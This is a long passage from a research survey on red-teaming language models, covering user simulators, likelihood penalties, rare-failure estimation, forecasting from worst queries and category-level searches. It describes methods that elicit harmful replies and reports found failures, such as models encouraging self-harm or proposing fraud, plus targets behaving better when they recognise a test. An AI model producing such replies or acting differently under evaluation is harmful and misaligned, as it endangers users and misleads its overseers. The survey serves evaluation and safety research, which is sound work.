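Outside red-teaming, it is easy to find sets of plausible questions whose proportions differ from those in real use. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared 1,851 machine-generated questions for a student information system with 322 questions from students.

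| Feature | Generated questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Share about class schedules | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| Share about the academic calendar | none | 7.5% |
| Share answered by the three most-used sources | 15.1% | 44.4% |

A student could well have asked any one of the generated questions. Making the two sets the same size did not close the gap, so generating more questions in the same way would not help. The students' set is small and depends on who responded, but the difference between 8% and 27% is too large to be due to chance.

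Generated inputs can also match real ones on one statistic but differ on another. One of the machine-generated sets in *The Coverage Illusion* averaged 6.5 words per query, close to the 7.0 of real queries. But only 0.2% of its queries were single words, compared with 8.8% of the real ones, and only 0.5% had 16 words or more, compared with 6.6%.

### Training the reference model on users

The best reply to the sceptics is to compute the likelihood term with a different reference model. If general text is the wrong training data, developers can train that model on what users type.

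Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained such a model, UserLM-8b, on English conversations from WildChat to predict the user's messages instead of the assistant's. For each conversation, GPT-4o wrote a general summary of what the user wanted. UserLM learned to write the first message from that summary, to write later ones from the summary and the conversation so far, and to signal when the user would stop. The test conversations came from users who were not in the training data. The team also tested the model on PRISM, a separate collection of conversations. The perplexities below are for users' messages when the models did not get the summary.

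| Model | WildChat users | PRISM users |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 98.29 | 89.98 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned as an assistant | 26.19 | 40.25 |
| UserLM-8b | 5.60 | 14.92 |

The base model's figures are hard to interpret because a much smaller Llama base model had a perplexity of only 37.68 on the WildChat messages, although larger models normally predict text better. Perhaps the chat format raised the larger model's perplexity. The comparison with the assistant is more trustworthy, and PRISM is the fairer test because UserLM was not trained on it. On PRISM, UserLM's perplexity was lower than the assistant's by a factor of 2.7, which makes the real wording of a 20-token message about 400 million times more probable under UserLM. As the sceptics suspected, a general-purpose reference model assigns too little probability to the way ordinary users write, and training on users' messages removes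 much of the error.

The usual alternative is to ask an assistant model to play a user. Naous and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to spread information over several messages, keep them short and make occasional typos. The results still differed greatly from human writing.

| Measure | GPT-4o playing a user | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across first messages | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
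| Overlap with the wording of the summary | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| AI-text detector's average confidence that a person wrote it | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |

GPT-4o also did not always stay in character when playing the user. When the user had asked a multiple-choice question and the assistant said it was unsure and asked for the answer, GPT-4o gave one in about 61% of cases, compared with 6% for UserLM. Larger assistants were not reliably better at playing users, and user models that started from a base model predicted people better than those that started from an assistant.

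The choice of simulated user affects test results too. On 65 mathematics and programming tasks, a GPT-4o assistant scored 74.6% when another GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. But UserLM conveyed only about 76% of the information in the tasks, against 85% for GPT-4o, and it often added demands that weren't in the tasks. Real users might leave out more or less than UserLM did, so the lower score isn't necessarily more accurate.

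Evidence from real people is more encouraging. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports a study with human participants in which an assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 57.3% of comparisons against one trained with a role-playing simulator. Role-playing simulators can also be improved. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), adding profiles of individual users to the prompt made a simulator's ratings of assistants agree better with people's ratings.

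### What people ask and how they ask it

A user model changes the sceptics' first argument more than their third. To see why, let g be a user's goal, such as finding out whether two medicines are safe together. The probability of an input x in deployment is then

p(x) = Σ_g p(g) p(x | g)

where p(g) is the share of users with that goal and p(x | g) is the chance that someone with the goal sends exactly this message. UserLM works best when it is given a goal, which makes it mainly a model of p(x | g). The pharmacy's one customer in a hundred who asks about combining medicines is a fact about p(g). A search could choose that goal for 90% of its inputs and write each one exactly as a customer would.

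Without a stated goal, UserLM has an implicit p(g), which comes from WildChat. Naous and colleagues removed near-duplicate conversations before training, which cut the data from about 478,000 conversations to 384,000. This is sensible for learning varied language, but it reduces the weight of frequently repeated requests, which have the largest p(g). WildChat's users may also differ from a particular service's. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that a large proportion of them only talk about coding. The paper uses a more diverse selection of 5,000 users, which moves the proportions further from those in the original traffic.

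Even p(x | g) is difficult to get right for a whole population. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested 24 simulated users on coding and writing. They gave each simulator the goals from 5,000 real WildChat conversations per task, so the mix of goals was correct. A language model then described how the user behaved in every conversation, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to answers. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users appeared in each. Their main measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the proportions are identical.

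| Source of user messages | Divergence, coding | Divergence, writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |

On coding, the best simulators were nearly nine times as far from real users as other real users were, and the gap was wider on writing. UserLM did best of all 24 simulators on writing but was behind several others on coding. Both results may overstate its performance because its training data overlapped with the test conversations. A simulator can go wrong by doing things users rarely do or by omitting things they often do. A mixture of two simulators with different weaknesses was closer to real users than either was alone.

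The size of the gap between simulators and real users depends on what one compares. When Mehri and colleagues used the raw conversations instead of the descriptions of behaviour, all the simulators appeared close to real users. They attribute this to shared topics and vocabulary, which the common goals would produce anyway. In a check on the clusters, 15 people shown sets of three descriptions picked out the one from a different cluster 86.7% of the time, so the clusters capture differences that people can recognise. A likelihood score works on the words of a message, and the raw-conversation result suggests that simulators can match real users in wording and still behave very differently.

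Putting a user model into a red-team search would therefore remove some of the penalty on ordinary but untidy messages, but the search would still choose the goals. The user model would also reproduce the habits of the users in its training data. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) notes that simulators trained on conversation logs often imitate people better than prompted ones but are harder to adapt to new kinds of user. Naous and colleagues cite non-native English speakers in the Middle East, whose requests differ from those of native speakers in the United States. They suggest fine-tuning a general user model on a smaller collection of messages from the target group.

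## The view that the term hides rare failures

A likelihood term moves a search away from unusual inputs. Afshan suspected in 2013 that critical defects in large systems may depend on these inputs. A popular chatbot also receives so many messages that even very unusual ones keep arriving.

Suppose a chatbot fails in one conversation out of ten million. The chance that a random sample of a million conversations contains at least one failure is

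1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095

or about 10%. A service that handles a billion conversations will produce about 100 of these failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one, a tester would have to sample about 30 million conversations. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

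A failure can be this rare because the input is rare or because the bad reply is. The target might fail every time on a strange input that makes up a ten-millionth of its traffic, or once in a million tries on a question that makes up a tenth of its traffic. A likelihood term makes the strange input harder to find but doesn't steer the search away from the common question, so the worry about hidden failures applies mainly to strange inputs.

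### Severity and misuse

Rarity matters less when a failure is severe. Suppose an assistant gives the wrong opening hours in one conversation out of 10,000 and recommends a dangerous dose of medicine in one out of ten million. Over a billion conversations, it makes the first error 100,000 times and the second 100 times. If one dosing error is as bad as 100,000 errors about opening hours, the dosing errors do 100 times as much harm in total.

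Red-team rewards often can't give a severe failure enough weight to offset its rarity. In ASTPrompter, the target's reply can add at most 1 to the reward, however dangerous it is, while the penalty for improbable wording has no limit. A designer could fix this by scoring severity on a wider scale and keeping the likelihood term, so the objection that rare failures can be severe applies more to particular rewards than to the likelihood term itself.

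Misuse is harder to account for, because people who try to misuse a model are part of its deployment and some of them write text to which a language model assigns very low probability. Someone who finds an input that works can repeat it and pass it on, so its share of traffic may rise after release. In the bank example, garbled text made up 0.01% of inputs and caused 2% of failures. If it rose to 1% of inputs, the failure rate would triple to about 1.3%, and garbled text would cause two thirds of the failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives this kind of shift as a main reason to care about inputs that are now very rare.

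Much misuse looks ordinary, though. Alon and Kamfonas's detector missed every human-written jailbreak, and a likelihood-guided search could find attacks like those. Dropping the term also doesn't direct a search towards rare, serious failures, because most improbable text is nonsense, and Kwon and colleagues' generator got stuck producing it. Their experiment can't show which failures the term hides, because nobody had a complete list of failures.

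### What a clean result is worth

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur calculates how much finding no failures should raise a tester's confidence that the model is safe. The evidential ceiling of a test is the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between two hypotheses, given a fixed testing budget.

Take one hypothesis on which the model has an elevated harm rate of 0.001 and another on which it has an acceptable rate of 0.0005. The tester runs 520 independent prompts, the size of AdvBench, and sees no harmful reply. The chance of this clean result is 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59%, at the elevated rate and 0.9995⁵²⁰, or 77%, at the acceptable rate. The ratio of the two is

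(0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77

Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio, which is unrelated to the language-model likelihood term. The tester multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio. If the two hypotheses seemed equally probable beforehand, the probability of the elevated rate falls from 50% to about 44%, so the result is almost no evidence against it. One harmful reply among the 520 would give a ratio of 1.54 and raise the probability to 61%.

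The table shows how quickly clean results lose value as harm becomes rarer. The last column gives the number of prompts needed for a clean result to shift the odds tenfold when the acceptable rate is half the elevated one. The bottom row applies Kaur's formulas to the failure described at the start of this section.

| Elevated harm rate | Chance of 520 clean replies at that rate | Clean prompts needed for a tenfold shift |
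|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 460,514 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.99% | about 46 million |

If the elevated rate is 1 in 100, the same 520 prompts provide strong evidence. Even a result with one harmful reply would favour the safer hypothesis, because the elevated rate predicts about five. If there are no harmful replies, the upper limit on the harm rate for prompts of the kind tested is 0.57% at 95% confidence. That limit is useful for assessing common harms, but nearly useless for a failure that happens once in ten million conversations.

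These figures assume independent prompts, but searches tend to produce families of similar prompts. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones.

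### When a guided search finds nothing

The same reasoning works for an adaptive search, with one change. What matters is how often a complete run of the search would find harm in an unsafe model (call this e₁) and in an acceptably safe one (e₀). A run that finds nothing multiplies the odds by

(1 − e₁) / (1 − e₀)

A good search can be far more informative than a large benchmark. If a search finds harm in 90% of runs against unsafe models and 10% of runs against safe ones, one run that finds no harm has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, which lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 10%. A fixed set of prompts with harm rates of 0.001 for unsafe models and 0.0005 for safe ones would need about 4,400 clean replies to provide as much evidence.

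A likelihood term can remove that advantage for some failures. If the unsafe model fails only on text to which the reference model assigns very low probability, a search with a strong likelihood term might find harm in 12% of runs against the unsafe model and 10% against the safe one (these numbers are invented). A run that finds no harm would then be 0.98 times as likely with the unsafe model as with the safe one (0.88/0.90), so it would hardly change the odds, even if the search had tried 100,000 prompts. The same search might still provide good evidence about failures on fluent text.

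Kaur stresses that the 100,000 prompts count as one trial, because each depends on the results of earlier ones. For a second trial, the tester has to start again with a new random seed and no information from the first.

A search with a high attack success rate can still provide little evidence of safety when it finds no harm. Suppose a search finds harm in 90% of runs against unsafe models and 85% of runs against safe ones. Five runs that find no harm are then slightly weaker evidence of safety than one such run of a search with rates of 90% and 10%.

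To estimate e₁, a tester needs a positive control, a model known to have the failure. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them. A control that fails on polite, ordinary questions would make a likelihood-guided search look reliable without showing whether it misses failures on improbable inputs. A better test would also plant such failures and compare runs with and without the likelihood term.

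A control can still give too high an estimate if the target behaves better when it recognises a test. A likelihood term might help, since strange prompts are probably easier to recognise as tests than ordinary ones.

### Likelihood as a weight

A tester can keep likelihood without letting it hide anything, by searching for failures everywhere and applying importance weights to the results afterwards.

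*Low Probability Estimation*, by a former member of the Alignment Research Center, describes a tester who has a detector for catastrophic outputs and enough computing power to run 10,000 inputs. The tester wants to know the probability of a catastrophic output even when it is below one in 10,000. In 2024, Wu and Hilton, who worked at the same organisation, tried four estimators on a small version of this problem.

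They tested transformers with one, two and four layers, which were tiny even then. They specified eight input distributions, such as English words or fragments of Python code, and drew each token independently of the others. The "failure" was the model ranking one particular token as the most likely to come next. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and distribution to find the true probabilities, and kept 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimator was then limited to 65,536 model calls, too few for random sampling to produce most of these events even once.

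Two of the estimators search for inputs that cause the event and reweight them. The simpler one changes the probability of each token at position i from pᵢ(x) to

qᵢ(x) ∝ pᵢ(x) exp(sᵢ(x)/T)

where sᵢ(x) measures how much that token pushes the model towards the event on average, and T controls the strength of the tilt. This is the formula for the best generator under a KL penalty, with T in place of β, but here the method knows both pᵢ and qᵢ exactly and can compute the importance weights. Because s depends on the inputs that q produces, the method updates them in turn.

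That estimator treats tokens separately, so it can miss events that depend on a combination of tokens, such as two matching words. The other search-based estimator scores the whole input and takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step it proposes changing one token, using a method adapted from a well-known jailbreaking algorithm, and accepts or rejects the change so that it samples inputs in the intended proportions.

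The remaining two estimators don't need to find an input that triggers the event. One records the model's internal state on random inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, so that n real records give n² artificial ones, and counts how many would trigger the event. This works well only if the parts are independent, not just uncorrelated. The other, the crudest of all the estimators, measures how far the chosen token's score falls below the top score, fits a bell curve to that gap, and uses the curve to estimate the chance that the gap closes.

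Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a loss that depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. The loss is about 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and about 6.7 for one ten times too low. Both search-based methods did better than recombining parts, which did better than the bell curve. The bell curve barely improved on guessing the same number for every token. The token-by-token search was better on the smaller models, and the random walk was better on the larger ones.

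These scores somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice. The search-based estimators often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to tokens whose true probabilities they knew. A tester studying a real rare failure has no known probabilities to fit such a curve to.

The whole approach also depends on the search finding the failure, because otherwise there is nothing to reweight and the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton give the extreme case of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. It is infeasible to search for an input that produces a given hash, but one can work out the probability of that hash by treating the output as random. For this reason, they remain interested in methods based on the model's internal states, although those methods performed worse in their experiments.

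They point out that any red-teaming method can become an estimator if someone can compute the importance weights. This is often difficult, because many searches that edit one prompt at a time assign no probability to their prompts. Tokens drawn independently also don't form sentences, and most failures that worry people involve more than one token of output.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

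Jones and colleagues test a modest random sample of queries instead of searching, and use the worst ones to forecast what a larger sample would contain.

Instead of recording whether each query caused a failure, they measure its elicitation probability, which is the chance f(x) that a reply to query x shows the behaviour. A query that failed no tests can still have a chance of one in a million, and it is more worrying than one with a chance of one in a trillion. They convert these probabilities to scores,

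ψ(x) = −log(−log f(x))

and take the ten highest. A result from extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for many distributions the score of the worst query in n rises in a straight line with log n. They fit the line and extend it.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, so it is two thirds as large. A straight line in ψ means that the exponent shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The forecast probability is therefore about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. A developer who saw only the first 1,000 queries would find none with more than a one-in-10,000 chance of failure.

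In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and Jones and colleagues measured how likely several Claude models were to reply with a particular harmful sentence. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of that reply among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time in the misuse tests when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000.

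The extreme-value method's average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the queries instead of the worst ten, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Its forecasts were also too low, and so falsely reassuring, 72% of the time, against 34% for the extreme-value method.

Calculating the probability of one exact sentence takes little compute but leaves out all the other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a revealing keyword. In three quarters of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query's chance of failure would exceed 50%.

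The forecasts were checked over at most three powers of ten, and nobody has tested whether the line stays straight out to billions of queries. It could bend suddenly if a new kind of input appears. A phrase that occurs in one query in a million and always causes a failure would almost certainly be missing from a sample of 1,000, and the ten worst queries in that sample would not help predict it.

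Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that optimisation can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss others because it searches in the wrong place or gets stuck. A likelihood term is meant to avoid the first problem but, on the view discussed here, makes the second more common.

### Reaching rare prompts in stages

A more recent method, RARETRAP, combines an active search with a probability that stays meaningful. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) fix a distribution over prompts before any search.

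To make a prompt, the method draws 200 random numbers from a normal distribution. A fixed function maps them to 40 points in the token-embedding space of a small language model, the surrogate. The method then replaces each point with the nearest token, and the 40 tokens together are the prompt. This procedure doesn't make the tokens form a sentence, but it does give every prompt a definite probability.

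The target model answers, and the method measures how severe the answer is. Eshra and colleagues tested two behaviours that waste computing power, which were replies of at least 20,000 tokens and replies that repeat themselves almost completely. The search then proceeds in levels:

1. Test 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 with the most severe replies. The least severe of these sets the first threshold.
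2. Make small random changes to the 100, rejecting any change that takes a reply back below the threshold, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
3. Keep the top 100 of these, which sets a higher threshold, and repeat until at least a tenth of the prompts reach the target.

Each completed level has a probability of 0.1 given the one before, so the probability of the target event is a product:

estimate = 0.1 × 0.1 × … × (share of the last set that reaches the target)

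For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, then 8,118, and finally the target of 20,000. After 3,700 prompts, the estimated probability of reaching the target was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. Random sampling with the same budget would have found about one reply that long. The likelihood is used in the rules for accepting changes, which keep the prompts within each level in proportion to their original probability, so the search can reach extreme prompts and still estimate how rare they are.

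Eshra and colleagues ran the method five times in each of four cases and compared the results with random sampling. In each case, the average of the five estimates fell within the 95% confidence interval from random sampling. They claim accuracy only over the range of probabilities in those comparisons, although they report estimates down to about two in 10,000. Many of the behaviours were also not rare. In 16 of the 40 tests on open models, at least a tenth of the first 200 prompts triggered the behaviour, so the method did not need a second level.

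The estimated chance of a 20,000-token reply depended heavily on whether the surrogate was the target model itself or a small model, Qwen3-0.6B.

| Target model | Target as surrogate | Qwen3-0.6B as surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

For Nemotron, changing the surrogate changed the measured failure rate by a factor of nearly 60. Both columns can be right because they give failure rates for different distributions of prompts, but neither distribution is that of the model's users. Eshra and colleagues present the results as controlled reference measures, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". A developer can use one surrogate to compare several models on equal terms, but can't use it to predict how many customers will get a runaway reply.

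### Rare replies to ordinary prompts

Other researchers look for failures that are rare because the target seldom gives the bad reply. They can keep the prompts natural without excluding these failures, but a search that relies on randomly sampled replies gets very little guidance. If one prompt produces a harmful reply once in a million tries and another once in a billion, a few hundred replies to each will almost certainly show no difference.

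Transluce, a non-profit research lab, developed the propensity bound to provide that guidance. In its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, the lab describes the bound as a lower limit on how often and how strongly a model's replies meet criteria written in ordinary language. Transluce used the bound to train agents that write realistic prompts, and tested the agents on open models including Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The agents found ordinary-seeming prompts that led models to encourage self-harm.

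Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, explains that the method samples replies from a separate proposal model to get a smoother reward. The textbook form of such a bound shows how this can work. Let v be a proposal model that writes only replies showing the behaviour. If P is the chance that the target shows the behaviour in reply to prompt x, then

log P ≥ average over replies y from v of [ log p_target(y | x) − log v(y | x) ]

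The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. Suppose v produces two harmful replies equally often, and the target would produce them with probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸. Dividing each by 0.5 gives 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁸, and averaging their logarithms gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁷. If these are the only harmful replies, the true chance is about five times higher. The bound is loose, but it rises when a change to the prompt makes either reply more probable, so the search can improve a prompt long before anyone sees it cause a failure.

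Likelihood is much easier to justify for replies than for prompts. The target model writes the replies in deployment, so its probabilities for them are the actual deployment probabilities, provided that the test uses the same settings. If the unmodified target assigns an extremely low probability to a reply, that reply will be extremely rare after the same prompt.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same fact to get an estimate instead of a bound. The researchers alter the target's internal activity to make unsafe replies more common, sample from the altered model, and reweight each reply by its probability under the original. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 for a given prompt. In 500 tries, the original model would produce such a reply even once only about 5% of the time. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling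 for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. As the replies are generated, their method periodically uses the model's internal state to judge which ones seem to be heading towards the failure, and gives those more of the sampling budget.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes estimating how often rare events happen from exploring what they are like. Developers need the probability to help them decide whether to worry, and transcripts to help them find the cause. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026), also from Transluce, did the exploring on a large scale, searching for single user messages that set off unexpected behaviour in six recent open models and publishing more than 1,300 patterns. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked in English about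 the ethics of an overcrowded lifeboat. The researchers sampled many more replies for each pattern to estimate how often the behaviour recurs, and found that some behaviours appeared in 1% of replies and others consistently.

A 1% failure rate on an ordinary message could matter a great deal to a large service. This catalogue is good evidence that a search restricted to natural prompts can still find surprising failures. It can't show how many failures on unnatural prompts such a search would miss. Its percentages are also per reply, not per user.

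The same limit applies to tools that report frequencies. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates scenarios to test for a given behaviour and measures how often and how severely it occurs across them, so the frequencies depend on the scenarios. Anthropic similarly advises caution about the frequency estimates from its own automated audits, because the search aimed for interesting failures and the scenarios often include details tailored to the models under test.

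### What the estimates take for granted

All these methods need an automatic grader to detect failures, and the grader must be extremely accurate when failures are rare. If it wrongly flags one safe reply in 10,000 and the real failure occurs once in ten million, a random sample will contain about 1,000 false alarms for every true one. A search can add more false alarms by finding replies that the grader misjudges. An early version of the WeirdChat grader for self-harm, for instance, counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues had people review the transcripts the search found, then revised the grader's criteria until its verdicts consistently matched the reviewers'.

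The reference distribution is a more basic problem. Wu and Hilton drew tokens independently, Eshra and colleagues used a surrogate's embeddings, and Jones and colleagues assumed that evaluation queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries. As in the bank example, an error in the reference distribution biases the estimate, and drawing more samples makes the estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

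Wu and Hilton suggest a partial way round this for catastrophic behaviour, which is to use a distribution wide enough to give some probability to any input that could occur in deployment. Suppose no input is more than c times as common in deployment as under this wide distribution. Then

deployment failure rate ≤ c × failure rate under the wide distribution

This would cover even misusers whose habits nobody can predict, but it requires testers to establish extremely low failure rates. If c is a million, then to guarantee fewer than one failure in ten million, a tester has to show that the rate under the wide distribution is below 10⁻¹³. The rarest events in Wu and Hilton's experiments had a probability of 10⁻⁹, in models with at most four layers. For whole messages, c would probably be far larger than a million, because a wide distribution has to spread its probability over so many possible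 texts.

Schwettmann acknowledges that Transluce's searches find situations where a behaviour might occur but don't show how likely those situations are in the real world. She proposes measuring behaviour directly on user data when testers have access to it, and building realistic simulated users to compare models.

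## The view that realism should come from user data

Companies that run chatbots already have records of the real use that a likelihood term is meant to approximate. In 2026, two teams built tests from such records or public samples of them. One team searches over descriptions of what people ask and uses a model trained on real queries to write the inputs. The other replays real conversations with a new model, without any search. Neither method needs a likelihood score for individual inputs.

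### Searching over kinds of query

Abstractive red-teaming, a method from Rahn and colleagues, searches over categories, which are short descriptions such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." Each statement in a description is an attribute. A search that tunes the wording of one prompt can easily end with a sentence that nobody will ever type. But if most queries in a category cause a failure, the exact wording matters less, and the failure will occur when people send queries of that kind.

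The team started with 1.4 million public queries, about half from WildChat and a third from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Claude 3.7 Sonnet described each query with ten attributes covering its content, tone, style and format, which the team combined into categories of one to four attributes. They then trained a category generator, which produces each category roughly as often as it occurs in the data, and a query generator, which writes a query that fits a given category. In the formula for simulated users, the category corresponds to the goal g, and the query generator models p(x | g).

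The failures were breaches of 12 principles, such as "The assistant should not be sexist," from the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models. For each principle, a reward model scores how badly a reply breaks it. The method scores a category by sampling 16 queries, sending them to the target model and averaging the scores of the replies.

Rahn and colleagues search for high-scoring categories with two algorithms. Category-level reinforcement learning (CRL) trains the category generator, which writes categories in pairs. Each update makes the higher-scoring category in a pair more probable and the other less probable.

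Query-category iteration (QCI) trains nothing. It works in rounds:

1. Sample 240 queries from random categories and keep the five that drew the worst replies.
2. Have Claude 3.7 Sonnet list the attributes that those five queries share. The list is the new category.
3. Sample another 240 queries, some from the new category, some from versions of it with attributes left out, and some from random categories.
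4. Keep the worst five of the old and new queries together, and return to step 2.

Leaving attributes out helps show which ones matter. If queries without an attribute still get bad replies, they enter the top five and the attribute drops off the shared list. Each run quickly settles on one kind of query, so the team did 15 runs in parallel and kept the best result.

### Why the wording escapes the pressure

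CRL never trains the query generator. The generator writes new queries every time, so the search can't retain a phrase that scored well by chance. An odd wording affects one score out of 16 and no later ones.

This protection is incomplete, because Rahn and colleagues found that CRL reached better averages when they trained it on the highest of the 16 scores, so one terrible reply could raise a category's score during training. QCI also stores individual queries between rounds, and only summarising them as attributes reduces the influence of their wording. But both algorithms are judged at the end by a category's average score, which a single odd query can't raise much.

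### What the search found

The baseline draws random categories from the untrained category generator and keeps the best one. In a summary of the work, Rahn and colleagues liken this to "simulating a deployment". Every method could send the target 102,400 queries, enough for the baseline to try 6,400 categories. These are the average scores of the best categories for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five of the principles:

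| Principle concerns | Random sampling | CRL | QCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse of the user | 0.38 | 9.80 | 6.55 |
| AI supremacy | 2.87 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| Illegal activity | −2.25 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| Religious discrimination | −0.90 | 4.84 | 5.32 |
| Unethical behaviour | −1.31 | 2.10 | 0.89 |

The scores have no natural unit and are comparable only within a row. A three-point gap means the reward model predicts that a judge would call the higher-scoring exchange the worse one about 95% of the time. Both algorithms beat random sampling on all 12 principles. CRL beat QCI on 11 of them, though QCI needed fewer queries to find good categories. For Gemma, Qwen and GPT-4.1-Mini, both algorithms also beat random sampling on the three principles reported in the main comparison. The other three of the seven target models, all versions of Claude, appear only in examples.

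In one example, GPT-4.1-Mini listed improvised blades and lockpicks when asked for prison survival tools. Claude Opus 4.1 proposed staging accidents and forging vehicle titles when asked for business ideas in the grey market for cars, which is unofficial but legal. Llama was far more likely to predict that AI would rule humanity when the user asked for a timeline of future technology in Chinese, formatted as a list. A tester would be unlikely to think of that combination, though no part of it is improbable text.

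Not every example is clearly a failure. When asked in Chinese for a chatty essay about the Spring Festival, Claude Sonnet 4 reminisced about its childhood. Rahn and colleagues count this as a false claim to a life history, but someone who requests such an essay may well want the narrator to describe a childhood.

The search often found categories in which users openly try to provoke the model. To get innocent queries, the team added a filter model that gives the minimum reward to any query that asks too explicitly for bad behaviour. They used this filter to find the surprising examples, but not to compute the scores in the table. The table therefore shows that searching beats sampling, but not by how much for ordinary users.

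### Can a category drift away from real use?

Both algorithms search for a high average score and don't account for how common a category is, so they can favor a narrow category over a broader one that causes more failures. For example, dropping one attribute might halve the failure rate but make the category ten times as common. The broader category would then cause five times as many failures, but the search would still favor the narrower one.

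CRL showed this drift as training went on. Its categories gained attributes, some reaching ten or more, and the queries within them became more alike. On the abuse principle, its best category for GPT-4.1-Mini required queries to contain instructions to be rude, strong profanity in Spanish, the closing word "Comenzamos!" and more than ten other attributes. Even the mildest sampled reply was extremely insulting, but hardly anyone will send such a query.

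Categories shrink quickly as they gain attributes. If each attribute independently fits one query in ten, four attributes together fit 100,000 queries out of a billion, and ten fit one in ten billion. Real attributes tend to occur together, so the true shares would be larger, but each added attribute can only narrow a category.

Long categories may also affect the wording of the queries. The query generator learned from categories with at most four attributes, so a description with ten or more is unlike anything in its training data. Rahn and colleagues left out a KL penalty that would have kept the category generator near its starting point, because the penalty made training unstable. They argue that scoring categories through the query generator helps keep the categories coherent. QCI limits the number of attributes, and its categories are usually broader.

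Models usually fail less often on broader categories. Rahn and colleagues removed attributes at random from the grey-market category for Claude Opus 4.1, and the scores fell steadily as they removed more. In another category, users ask Claude 3.5 Haiku, in Russian, for a set number of drawbacks of Paris based on tourists' complaints. The model described migrants as a problem in 29% of its replies. Replacing the language, the city, the source of the complaints or the format lowered that rate in every variation they tried. The 29% is a failure rate within one category, and they did not estimate what share of real traffic any category makes up.

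The untrained category generator doesn't supply those shares either. The team removed exact duplicates, cut back some heavily repeated requests (such as instructions to act as a "Midjourney Prompt Generator"), and mixed in queries from datasets built for training chatbots. For the online pharmacy, abstractive red-teaming would probably find the questions about combining medicines, but the pharmacy would need its own logs to measure how rare they are.

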